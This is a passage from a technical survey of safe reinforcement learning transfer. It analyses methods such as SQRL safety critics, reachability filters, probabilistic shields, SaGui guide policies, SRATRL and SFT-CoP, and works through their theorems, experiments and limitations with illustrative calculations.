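The test also covers only one change, a 25 per cent increase in grip. Success with more grip doesn't show that the critic would be reliable on a slippery floor, where the robot's feet might slide after a command that used to be safe. The paper also leaves unclear whether the critic kept learning during fine-tuning. If it did, the robot may have stayed safe because new data corrected the critic, rather than because the critic's old estimates still held.

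In a further Minitaur experiment, the researchers randomised the foot friction and the masses of the body and legs. They report that the agent could learn safely and suggest that the approach could help transfer policies from simulation to physical robots. They don't give the ranges or a failure rate, or say whether they also randomised these values in pre-training. If they did, the critic could have learned about many combinations of friction and mass in advance, which is a much easier test than encountering them for the first time in the target task. Later studies varied mass and friction more widely.

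Srinivasan and colleagues left physical robots to future work. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), which uses a different method, has since reported fine-tuning a simulator-trained policy on a physical system while satisfying the safety constraint throughout.

### Choosing how much risk to accept

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested whether the safety threshold controls how much risk the agent takes. Using the lava pits again, they set the action noise to 0.2, twice its usual value, and compared thresholds of 0.05 and 0.2. The agent took the long way round at the lower threshold but went straight between the pits at the higher one, despite the noise. Both choices were consistent across several trials.

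The researchers describe 0.2 as a maximum failure probability, but the threshold can allow a higher one because the risk is discounted. With the discount of 0.65 that they list for this task, an action with a 30 per cent chance of a fall at the next step has a risk of 0.65 × 0.3, or 0.195, and passes. The threshold of 0.05 would reject the same action, since it allows at most about an 8 per cent chance of a fall at the next step.

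The critic can reject a fall that is certain to happen up to three steps ahead at a threshold of 0.2, and up to six at 0.05. An agent with the lower threshold tolerates less risk and has more time to turn back. The experiment shows that the threshold affects behaviour in the expected direction, but it doesn't show that a threshold tuned in pre-training will suit a different task.

### From walls to poles and people

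Earlier in 2020, Knight and Achiam changed the obstacles, rather than the robot's speed or friction, in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents earned reward for moving forward down a long, cluttered hallway and incurred a cost for touching an obstacle. In pre-training, the obstacles were walls, whose positions changed a little in each episode so that the agent couldn't memorise them. In one target task, poles replaced the walls. In the other, the obstacles were simulated people performing random movements from a motion-capture database.

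The simulations used two robots, each with a low-resolution depth camera. Point controls its heading and forward speed directly, while Doggo has four legs and must learn to walk. The agents learned with a version of SAC that adds a second critic to predict costs and a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost within a limit. Unlike SQRL, this method doesn't mask risky actions before the agent takes them, so anything learned about avoiding obstacles has to be in the policy itself.

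Knight and Achiam list a cost limit of 0.01 per step, or 10 for a full episode of 1,000 steps. The following table compares agents trained from scratch in the target task with agents that had trained only among walls.

| Robot and obstacles | Return, from scratch | Cost, from scratch | Return, zero-shot | Cost, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1090 | 0.4 | 756 | 1000 |
| Point, people | 1040 | 16 | 935 | 5.5 |
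| Doggo, poles | 800 | 1.8 | 877 | 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | 965 | 2.2 | 946 | 3.9 |

Doggo transferred well. Its zero-shot costs were higher than those of agents trained from scratch, but they stayed well within the limit, even though Doggo had never encountered poles or people. Among the poles it also earned more reward than the agent trained from scratch, perhaps because it had already learned to walk.

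The Point robot failed badly among the poles, with a cost of 1000. That is 100 times the limit and averages one unit for every step of a full episode. Its return fell by only 31 per cent, so someone who monitored the reward alone would have greatly underestimated the problem.

The reward function, the cost function and Point's body were all unchanged. But Point had never seen a round object, and Knight and Achiam warn that a transferred agent can get stuck trying to pass between poles. Point's policy had learned to avoid walls but not obstacles in general, so keeping the same reward function doesn't guarantee safe zero-shot transfer. The researchers don't explain why Doggo didn't have the same problem. The difference between the two robots could be partly chance, since there is only one figure per condition and no measure of variation between runs.

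Among people, Point did better without further training than the agent trained from scratch, whose cost of 16 exceeded the limit. This seems surprising because people move and poles don't, but the two tasks counted cost differently. A simulated person can fall on top of the robot, so the researchers counted only the robot's first contact with each person. A robot that leaned against a pole could incur a cost repeatedly, so we can't tell from the table whether people were really easier to avoid.

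Knight and Achiam also let Doggo continue training in both target tasks. It accumulated much less cost than an agent trained from scratch and earned similar rewards. As with SQRL, this comparison counts only costs in the target task, not contacts with walls during pre-training. They show these learning curves only for Doggo, so it is unclear how quickly Point would have learned to deal with poles, or how much cost it would have incurred while learning. They attribute the overall success mostly to the similarity between the two environments.

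At each step, the agent received its previous reward and cost as extra inputs, and its network had a memory. It learned to step back when it incurred a cost. Without this information, a small error in its expectations could leave it leaning against a wall and incurring a cost at every step. When the researchers removed these inputs in an experiment with Doggo, the robot became significantly less safe.

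That experiment used the original walls, so it shows that feedback helps an agent learn to be safe but doesn't measure its effect on transfer. The agent also gets the feedback only after a contact, which can help a robot that bumps gently into a wall but not the Minitaur, whose episode ends with its first fall.

### Later tests of what to transfer

When an agent brings both a policy and safety knowledge into a new task, either could explain an improvement. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tried to separate their effects in a transfer from pressing buttons to reaching a goal. An agent that started with the old policy learned the new task faster than one that started from scratch. Adding the old safety model, which predicts how near danger is, sped up learning further, even with the model frozen. Letting the model adapt improved both learning speed and constraint satisfaction.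 This supports SQRL's idea that safety knowledge helps beyond what a pre-trained policy provides, although here the agent used that knowledge as an input instead of a mask.

Tomilin and colleagues found less consistent benefits. In their curriculum experiments, agents learned under a cost limit in easier versions of a task before moving to the hardest version. This resembles SQRL's move from a slower walk to a faster one, except that the agents carried over their networks without a filter on their actions. The curriculum improved performance in a walking task and a humanoid task, and for most algorithms in a robot-arm task, but it didn't help in a navigation task.

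Some agents trained in the opposite order, first learning the hardest version with no regard for cost and then training with a safety algorithm. This helped in the walking task, where agents trained directly had been too cautious to use much of their cost budget. In the robot-arm task, the unconstrained policy had learned to do the task in ways that broke the cost limit, and only one of the safety algorithms brought it back within the limit.

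## What must hold for learned safety to survive a new reward?

A safety critic that was accurate in the pre-training environment can be wrong in the new task, even though the new reward function changes neither the physics nor what counts as a failure, and the critic's formula doesn't contain the reward.

One reason is that each estimate assumes the agent will follow a particular policy after the action. Training on the new reward produces a different policy, which may take more risks later. The other reason is that the new reward can lead the agent into states that the pre-training data never covered. A robot that has only walked slowly has no data on long, fast strides, so its critic has to extrapolate.

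### SQRL's safety theorem

Srinivasan and colleagues offer a theorem according to which a pre-trained critic keeps the agent safe throughout fine-tuning. It states that every policy the agent passes through while learning the target task satisfies, once masked,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_{\text{safe}}^{\,t}\, I(s_t)\Big] < \epsilon.$$

The theorem rests on four assumptions, which they make for the analysis but not for the experiments:

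1. The critic is accurate. For every state and action in its experience, it gives the true discounted probability of failure.
2. Failure is never slightly likely. The probability that an action leads to an unsafe state is either zero or greater than $\epsilon$.
3. The pre-training data cover every state and action that the agent meets during fine-tuning.
4. In every safe state, some action has a non-zero probability of leading to another safe state.

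The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the masked policy's discounted failure probability reached $\epsilon$. At some point the policy would have to take an action that can lead directly to an unsafe state. By the second assumption, the action does so with probability above $\epsilon$, so the critic's estimate for it is also above $\epsilon$, and the mask would already have removed it.

The last step of the proof omits the discount. If an action leads to failure at the next step with probability $P$, the critic's estimate of that risk is $\gamma_{\text{safe}}P$. The proof therefore needs $\gamma_{\text{safe}}P \ge \epsilon$, which is stronger than the published assumption that $P > \epsilon$. With SQRL's default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, $P$ must be at least 0.143. An action that fails with probability 0.12 meets the published assumption but can still pass the mask.

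The repair is to require every non-zero failure probability to exceed $\epsilon/\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. The mask then removes every action that could cause an immediate failure, whatever the policy would do afterwards. As long as some action always passes the mask, the agent never fails. This version does hold under a new reward, but few robots satisfy its conditions, because random disturbances usually make risk rise gradually. As an agent on a narrow bridge moves towards the edge, its chance of falling at the next step passes through 1 per cent and 5 per cent, which violates the assumption.

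The fourth assumption is also too weak as written. A robot that has a 99 per cent chance of falling whatever it does still satisfies the assumption, because it has a 1 per cent chance of staying upright, but the mask would reject all its actions. The proof requires every state the agent can reach to have at least one action that passes the mask.

The theorem also assumes, without stating it, that the dynamics don't change. The critic estimates failure under $P_{\text{pre}}$ and the agent moves under $P_{\text{target}}$, but the proof uses $P$ for both. Suppose a fast turn never toppled the robot in pre-training but topples it half the time on a new floor. The critic still gives the turn zero probability of failure, so the mask allows it, even though all four assumptions hold as written. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the Minitaur experiment with extra friction, and changed dynamics need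 separate bounds.

### A frozen critic and a new policy

This example is an illustrative calculation, not a result from the paper. An agent can either wait, which is harmless, or take a shortcut, which fails with probability 0.12 and otherwise returns it to the same state. The agent tried the shortcut in pre-training, but its final policy always waits. Under that policy, the critic accurately rates the shortcut at 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the shortcut is allowed.

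Now a new reward pays the agent for every shortcut, and the new policy takes one at every step. Its discounted risk $R$ includes the danger of all the later shortcuts:

$$R = 0.7\,(0.12 + 0.88R), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{0.084}{1 - 0.616} \approx 0.219.$$

This is more than twice the threshold. The probability of failing within 30 steps, the length of an episode in SQRL's navigation task, is $1 - 0.88^{30}$, or 0.98. The frozen critic still rates each shortcut at 0.084, which is correct for one shortcut followed by waiting, but the new policy never waits. The mask therefore never intervenes, even though the critic's data are sound and all four of the theorem's published assumptions hold.

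A frozen critic does limit the damage somewhat. Any action that passes has at most a probability of $\epsilon/\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ of failing at the next step. If the agent takes that much risk at every step, its discounted risk is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma_{\text{safe}}+\epsilon}.$$

With SQRL's defaults, this worst case is 0.25 instead of the intended 0.1. Raising the discount to 0.99 increases it to 0.91. A higher discount lets the critic detect danger earlier, but it also makes the estimate more sensitive to a change of policy, because the estimate depends more on what the old policy would have done later.

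Recomputing the critic for the new policy solves the problem in this example, because the shortcut's rating rises to 0.219 and the mask rejects the shortcut. The rating crosses the threshold once the policy takes the shortcut in more than about 9.5 per cent of its steps. Just below that rate, a 30-step episode still has a 29 per cent chance of failure, because the threshold limits only the discounted risk.

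If the critic rates the masked policy, as SQRL's theory prescribes, no critic in this example is consistent with its own mask. Once the mask blocks the shortcut, the masked policy always waits, so the rating drops back to 0.084 and the mask has to allow the shortcut again. The rating then returns to 0.219, and the cycle repeats. SQRL's implementation avoids this cycle because it draws the next action from the unmasked policy, a choice that Srinivasan and colleagues made for a different reason.

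The critic can sometimes be recomputed without new failures. The Bellman equation requires a next state, which can come from stored pre-training data, and a next action, which can come from the new policy. If the dynamics are unchanged and the old data cover the new behaviour, those data are enough to evaluate the new policy. SQRL's published fine-tuning procedure starts with an empty replay buffer and doesn't recompute the critic from pre-training data.

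A frozen critic can also err on the side of caution, by forbidding a lean from which the new policy has learned to recover.

### Coverage

The critic can be recomputed from old data only if those data include the relevant states and actions. In symbols, if $d_{\text{pre}}(s,a)$ and $d_{\text{target}}(s,a)$ are the probabilities of meeting a state and action in the two tasks, coverage requires

$$d_{\text{target}}(s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d_{\text{pre}}(s,a) > 0.$$

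In the detailed version of their proof, Srinivasan and colleagues add that the pre-trained policy must give every action some probability. With unlimited data, this would help the agent reach more states, but in practice it may not be enough. If reaching a state takes ten unusual actions, each with probability 0.1, the agent gets there on average once in ten billion attempts. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest further study of queries to the critic about such unfamiliar states.

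A policy can also be safe in its own task without having learned much about safety in general. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, study an agent that follows a given policy except where a learned constraint forbids it. They prove that the constraint only has to allow the best safe action and exclude the "critical set", the dangerous actions that the policy would prefer to that safe action. It can wrongly allow other dangerous actions, because this policy would never choose them.

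They demonstrate this on a toy vehicle with one state variable and one control. With a fixed linear policy, the agent learned from 196 samples over 20 episodes and failed four times. Its constraint missed 43 per cent of the safe state-action pairs, but the resulting actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of only 2 per cent of the control range. With a policy that picked actions at random, the agent recovered all but about 9 per cent of the safe set from 197 samples.

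A partial constraint saves exploration on a single task, but it can be unsafe to transfer to a new one. A new reward changes which actions the policy prefers, and so changes the critical set. The constraint may wrongly allow a dangerous action that did no harm under the old policy but that the new policy prefers. Failure counts from pre-training can't reveal this error, because the old policy never tried the action.

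The random policy suggests exploring widely in pre-training instead of only practising one task. This was easy in a system with one state variable. A walking robot has many state variables, and random motor commands would mostly produce data about falls from a standing start.

### Staying safe under some policy

Instead of estimating how dangerous an action is under one policy, an agent can learn whether any policy could still keep it safe. This is the aim of reachability analysis. In the version that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, describe, an engineer first defines a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative exactly in the failure states. It could be the distance to an obstacle, for instance. If action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the state $f(s,a)$, the safety value is

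$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If it is negative, failure is unavoidable. SQRL's critic averages over the actions a given policy might take next, whereas this formula takes the safest action, so the formula contains neither a reward nor a policy.

In one of their tests, a car travels at 1 metre per second, can turn by at most 1.25 radians per second and has to avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 metres. If the car heads straight for the centre, geometry shows that it can't avoid a collision once it is within about 0.52 metres of the obstacle's edge. This distance doesn't depend on the car's destination.

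Massiani and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which failure can be avoided forever. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to random environments, where an action is safe only if every possible next state is in the kernel. The shortcut in the earlier example is forbidden because it has some chance of failing. Every allowed action leads to a state with another allowed action, so a new policy can choose any allowed action at each step and remain safe.

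Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which replaces an action only when it could take the agent out of the safe set, keeps the agent safe throughout training. Learning algorithms that normally converge still converge with the filter, and the best policy they can find with it earns as much reward as the best safe policy. As long as the dynamics and the failure states stay the same, engineers can compute the filter once and use it for any number of tasks. The theorem requires every episode to start inside the safe set.

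Demanding zero risk isn't always possible. If a gust of wind can topple a robot from any position, no state qualifies as safe. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve:

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s'),$$

with $\beta(s) = 1$ in unsafe states. This quantity doesn't depend on the reward either, but it assumes the most careful possible behaviour after the current action. A fixed threshold would therefore have the same weakness as the frozen critic. With a limit of 0.2, the shortcut would pass at every step, since its lowest achievable risk is only 0.12, and the agent would again almost certainly fail within 30 steps.

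Their solution is to carry a risk allowance from step to step. The allowances for the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, mustn't add up to more than the current one. Suppose the agent starts with 0.2 and takes the shortcut. A failure uses an allowance of 1, so the allowance $q$ that remains after a success has to satisfy

$$0.12 \times 1 + 0.88q \le 0.2,$$

which gives $q \le 0.091$. This is too little to take the shortcut again with certainty, although the agent could still take it with a probability of up to 0.76. The total probability of ever failing stays within 0.2, without a discount, both during and after training.

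The agent can compute this shield only if it knows the safety-relevant dynamics and the number of states is finite. *ProSh* (2025) does not require known dynamics and instead learns a backup critic, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. Its theory mainly covers deterministic environments.

### What a safe set costs to learn

In a finite environment, an agent can learn the safe set by trial and error, separately from the reward. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) splits the value of each state-action pair into a reward part and a barrier. The barrier is 0 if some policy can guarantee safety after that action and minus infinity if none can. The algorithm samples pairs it hasn't yet ruled out and marks a pair as unsafe if that pair causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked.

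The expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\rho$ is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, and $L$ is the longest delay before an unsafe action can reveal itself through damage. For 100 states, four actions, a $\rho$ of 0.1 and a delay of five steps, this comes to about 144,000 samples. Castellano and colleagues call the bound loose. It is still far lower than the usual bound for learning a nearly optimal policy, because the agent only has to detect danger and doesn't need to measure rewards precisely.

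The algorithm has to sample unsafe state-action pairs before it can rule them out, so some damage is unavoidable. It must also be able to start from any pair it chooses. Both requirements suit a simulator much better than a robot in its target task.

The bigger obstacle is the number of states. A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million cells for three state variables and a trillion for six. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes this exponential growth as the main reason exact methods were long limited to small systems. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous dimensions, while their simulated car has more than 40 observation dimensions. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) still lists the problem as an obstacle to practical use.

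Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the safety value. Nakamura and colleagues use a common variant with a discount, which ensures that repeated updates converge to a single answer:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The discount brings back the problem of limited foresight. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −0.1 from then on. With a discount of 0.99, the value ten steps before the failure is slightly positive, so a filter that checks only the value's sign would treat a doomed state as safe.

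In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a learned filter of this kind reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. Before each action, a second filter simulated taking that action and then following a learned fallback policy. It allowed the action only if the fallback policy could bring the car to a known safe state, such as a standstill. This second filter had no violations in two tasks with five runs each, and the trained policies matched or exceeded the rewards of the unfiltered methods. The filter required a simulator that could predict the outcome of every action while the agent was running. The two tasks had different obstacles, so the experiment didn't test whether one filter works for two rewards.

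Nakamura and colleagues come closer to such a test. They trained a filter for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets, using camera images and a learned model of how actions change the scene. The same filter prevented spills by a human operator, made a poor learned policy safer and didn't interfere with a good one, which suggests that it wasn't tied to a single policy. The tests with the human operator were only qualitative, but they also report that filtering reduced safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a base policy trained by imitation. They stress that even a perfectly computed value would give an assurance only with respect to the training data. The data therefore still need adequate coverage, even though taking the best action removes the old policy from the formula.

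### A mapping that preserves safety

Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns a safe policy that runs unchanged in the target task. The policy doesn't respond to the new reward, so it behaves as it did in pre-training and there is no new behaviour to rate.

Suppose a robot has to avoid a threat in both tasks but observes a goal only in the target task. The mapping $\Xi$ from target states to pre-training states then deletes the goal. The theorem requires the two tasks to have the same actions. It also requires the mapping to preserve expected costs:

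$$\Xi(s) = \Xi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; Q^c_\pi(s,a) = Q^c_\pi(s',a) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and target policy } \pi,$$

where $Q^c_\pi$ is the expected discounted cost of taking an action and then following $\pi$. If two target states differ only in details that the mapping deletes, those details mustn't affect safety. The goal's position is such a detail, but the friction of the floor usually isn't. Finally, the pre-training budget $d_{\text{pre}}$ mustn't exceed the target budget $d_{\text{target}}$. A policy trained to stay within a cost of 5 is acceptable if the target allows 8, but the theorem promises nothing if the target allows only 3.

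The proof has three steps:

$$Q^{c,\text{target}}_{\pi}(s,a) \;=\; Q^{c,\text{pre}}_{\pi}(\Xi(s),a) \;\le\; d_{\text{pre}} \;\le\; d_{\text{target}}.$$

The equality holds because the mapping preserves costs. The first inequality holds because the policy was safe in pre-training, and the second is the budget condition.

To prove the equality, Yang and colleagues construct the pre-training task from the target by averaging the costs and transition probabilities of all target states that map to the same pre-training state. They then imagine an agent that spends $T$ steps in the pre-training task before it switches to the target. When $T = 0$, the expected costs are trivially the same. Adding a step only averages over target states with equal expected costs, so the total doesn't change, and induction extends this to any number of steps. The theorem assumes that the safety dynamics match, so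 an engineer with an existing simulator would still have to show that it matches the target.

Read literally, the condition on the mapping is stricter than it needs to be. If two states differ only in whether the goal lies behind the threat or away from it, a policy that walks straight to the goal would run into the threat only in the first, so its expected costs differ and the condition fails. But the proof uses the condition only for policies transferred from pre-training, which can't respond to the goal, so it would be enough to require equal expected costs for those policies.

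The proof also uses a stricter definition of safety than a CMDP does. It requires the expected cost to stay within the budget for every state and action, whereas a CMDP limits only the average over the starting states, so a policy can satisfy it even if a few situations have very high costs. The proof still works for the average if the starting states of the target task map onto those of the pre-training task in the same proportions.

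The theorem leaves open how the agent learns the new task. A policy that can't observe the goal can reach it only by accident, so Yang and colleagues train a separate student that observes the full target state, with the safe policy as its guide. The theorem doesn't cover the student's choices, because they can depend on the goal. The agent's safety therefore depends on when the guide takes control.

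## Can a safe policy be carried over instead of a critic?

A safe policy can propose a better action, while a safety critic can only reject a bad one. Yang and colleagues built their method, SaGui (short for "safe guide"), on this difference. Its guide protects a student while the student learns the target task. Because the guide is trained without any task reward, it can be reused for many tasks.

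### A guide that has to move

With a cost budget and no task, a robot that stands still is as good a solution as any. The simplest remedy is to reward the guide for acting randomly. Such a guide was safe in Yang and colleagues' experiments but covered little ground, presumably because random movements in opposite directions tend to cancel out. They therefore added a bonus for the distance covered in each step:

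$$r_{\text{guide}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[\delta\big(f(s_t),\, f(s_{t+1})\big)\big],$$

where $f$ extracts part of the state, such as the robot's position, and $\delta$ measures distance.

The bonus rewards movement, not reaching new places. A robot circling in an empty corner gets the same bonus as one crossing the room at the same speed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus doesn't explicitly promote exploration, but it clearly widened the area their guide covered when combined with random actions.

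### A student that imitates while it is unsafe

The student starts from scratch, and two terms supplement its task reward:

$$r_{\text{student}} = r_{\text{target}} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid \Xi(s))}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s)} - \alpha \log \pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s).$$

The last term is SAC's usual bonus for randomness. The middle term penalises actions that the student is more likely to pick than the guide is. If the student picks an action with probability 0.5 and the guide would pick it with probability 0.01, the logarithm is −3.9.

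The weight $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint, so it grows while the student is over its cost budget. In the example, the penalty is about 2 when $\beta$ is 0.5 but only 0.04 when $\beta$ is 0.01. The student therefore imitates the guide closely while its own behavior is unsafe and can concentrate on the task once it is safe.

Imitation takes time to work, so SaGui also controls which policy acts. Under its main rule, called control-switch, the student starts every episode and acts until it incurs a cost. The guide then acts until the episode ends, so the student can incur a cost on at most one step per episode.

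Yang and colleagues train the guide to stay within the budget from any state in its own data, so that it can take over partway through an episode. But an unskilled student may reach dangerous states that the guide has never visited, where that training offers less assurance.

Control-switch also reacts to a cost instead of predicting it. Like the contact feedback in Knight and Achiam's experiments, it can't help a robot such as the Minitaur, whose episode ends with its first fall.

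The student has to learn partly from actions the guide chose. SaGui weights each of these actions by the student's probability of choosing it divided by the guide's, and keeps this weight between 0.1 and 2. A quarter of each training batch comes from the guide's experience.

### SaGui in Safety Gym

Yang and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot senses nearby objects with a lidar distance sensor. The guide uses the same readings as the student, except those for the goal. Each unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

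| Environment | Robot | Obstacles | Placed at random in each episode | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | Robot | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | Robot, goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | Robot, goal, obstacles | 25 |

Yang and colleagues compared SaGui with five baselines. Four came from training CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a cost constraint to SAC, both from scratch and after pre-training with the distance bonus. The fifth, Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), used an expert that could already perform the target task. The team ran every experiment ten times.

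Only SaGui with control-switch and EGPO behaved safely throughout training. CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, trained from scratch, exceeded the budget early on and never became safe in the dynamic environment. SaGui soon earned about as much reward as EGPO, although its guide had no information about the goal. SaGui's student could also act safely without its guide in all three environments, while EGPO's student still needed its expert because its own policy was unsafe.

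Pre-training the two standard algorithms brought no clear benefit except for CPO in the static environment, and sometimes made the results worse. Knight and Achiam's Doggo robot, by contrast, accumulated much less cost when it continued from an earlier policy. But Doggo's reward stayed the same, whereas these agents were rewarded first for distance and then for reaching a goal. A safe starting policy offers little protection if training on the new reward quickly removes its safe behavior.

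Yang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of SaGui in the static environment. When the student always acted and the guide never took over, the student eventually became safe but exceeded the budget early in training. When the guide always acted, training was safe, but the student failed to learn a safe, high-performing policy. Replacing the adaptive imitation weight with a fixed or steadily shrinking one, or using a guide without the distance bonus, slowed learning but left safety unchanged.

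The timing of the takeover mattered too. An alternative rule used the guide almost all the time at first and then phased it out on a fixed schedule. It failed to keep training safe in the two harder environments, where the student had too little early practice of its own.

### Changing lanes under a teacher

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* adapts this design to simulated highway driving. Its method, SRATRL, trains a teacher with the same kind of distance bonus in a simpler driving environment. The student must then reach the rightmost lane quickly and without collisions. It can steer left or right, accelerate, brake or hold its speed. The cost measures how far the time gap to nearby vehicles falls below 1.2 seconds. At 20 metres per second the safe gap is 24 metres, and a gap of 18 metres gives a cost of 0.25.

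SaGui's guide takes over at the first cost, however small. SRATRL's teacher takes over only if the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which the algorithm updates after each round of training:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + \kappa\,(\rho^* - \hat{\rho}),$$

within fixed limits. Here $\hat{\rho}$ is the share of recent steps in which the teacher was in control, $\rho^*$ is a reference share and $\kappa$ is 0.5. A reference share of 5 per cent gave the highest reward. If the teacher was in control for 1 per cent of the steps, the threshold then rises by 0.02.

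Under this rule, a higher threshold leads to fewer interventions, and that drop raises the threshold further. The teacher may intervene less because the student has become safer or because the threshold has become more lenient, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

SRATRL ties the teacher's influence on learning to the constraint multiplier, much as SaGui does. It adds $\beta \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)$ to the reward when it trains the student's reward critic, so while the student is unsafe, the critic assigns lower values to actions the teacher would rarely take. It also gives less weight to teacher actions that the student would be unlikely to choose.

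The table shows the results in medium traffic. PPO-Lagrangian is a standard constrained algorithm that learns without a teacher.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Crash ratio | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 18.82 |
| Untrained student | 16.29 | 1.96 | 0.75 | 20.26 |
| Student trained with SRATRL | 47.34 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 21.80 |
| Student trained with fixed intervention only | 37.30 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 20.09 |
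| Teacher fine-tuned on the target | 44.62 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 20.48 |
| EGPO | 44.55 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 20.66 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 42.54 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 20.31 |

The teacher rarely crashed, but it drove slowly and earned little reward. The trained student earned more reward, drove faster and had a lower cost, so the teacher did not limit how safe the student could become. Across three traffic densities, SRATRL's average crash ratio was 75 per cent lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its speed was 6.9 per cent higher.

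The fixed-intervention result shows that protecting a student during training doesn't by itself teach it to be safe. This student had a teacher to take over in danger, but none of SRATRL's three additions: the adaptive threshold, the teacher's term in the reward and the weighting of the teacher's actions. It crashed in 39 per cent of tests, compared with 5 per cent for the agent that never had a teacher. A likely reason is that the teacher drove for the rest of every dangerous episode, so the student got little practice at recovering.

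The advantage also shrank in more realistic traffic. With recorded vehicle movements from US Highway 101, SRATRL's crash ratio was 0.09, against 0.10 for the fine-tuned teacher and 0.15 for PPO-Lagrangian. The recorded cars couldn't react to the agent, which may explain some of the crashes.

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* claims no formal safety guarantee. It proves a bound on how far the reward under shared control can differ from the teacher's, but the bound provides little information in practice. With the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, and a student that gives every action a probability of at least 1 per cent, the bound exceeds the largest possible difference unless more than 99.6 per cent of the disagreement between the two policies occurs while the teacher is in control.

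### Combining several old policies

An agent that has solved several tasks has a library of policies. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* introduces SFT-CoP, a method for combining these policies using successor features, which summarise what a policy is likely to encounter.

Suppose a task has three features: collecting a red object, collecting a blue object and stepping into a trap. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each when the agent follows it from the current state, say 3 red objects, 1 blue object and 0.2 traps. If a new task gives a reward of 1 for each red object and −0.5 for each blue one, the policy's value is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 2.5. The agent can calculate this without trying the policy on the new task, and it can calculate the expected cost from the number of traps.

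In general, if $\phi$ is the list of features, then $r = \phi^\top w_r$ and $c = \phi^\top w_c$ for some weights $w_r$ and $w_c$. With successor features $\psi^{\pi}$, the expected reward and cost of a policy are

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w_r \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w_c.$$

The agent combines the library by generalised policy improvement. For each action, it asks how much reward it would get if it took that action and then followed the best of its old policies, and it picks the action with the highest answer. With accurate estimates, the result is at least as good as every policy in the library, and it can be better because the agent can switch between them along the way. SFT-CoP also subtracts the cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

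$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \Big[ Q_r^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_c^{\pi_i}(s,a) \Big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. Suppose a bold policy earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, and a cautious one earns 6 at a cost of 1. Only the cautious policy stays within a cost budget of 2. The bold policy scores higher at $\lambda = 1$, by 6 to 5, but the cautious one scores higher at $\lambda = 2$, by 4 to 2.

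Finding the right price by training on the target task would use up the very interactions that transfer is supposed to save, so SFT-CoP estimates it from the library. It starts with $\lambda = 0$ and finds the best old policy at that price. If this policy exceeds the budget, $\lambda$ goes up, and otherwise it goes down, in smaller and smaller steps. In the example it settles at 4/3, where the two policies tie. This is the correct price for an agent that may mix policies: choosing the bold one a third of the time uses exactly the whole budget and earns 7.33. (The published update compares the budget with the policy's reward instead of its cost, which is presumably a misprint.)

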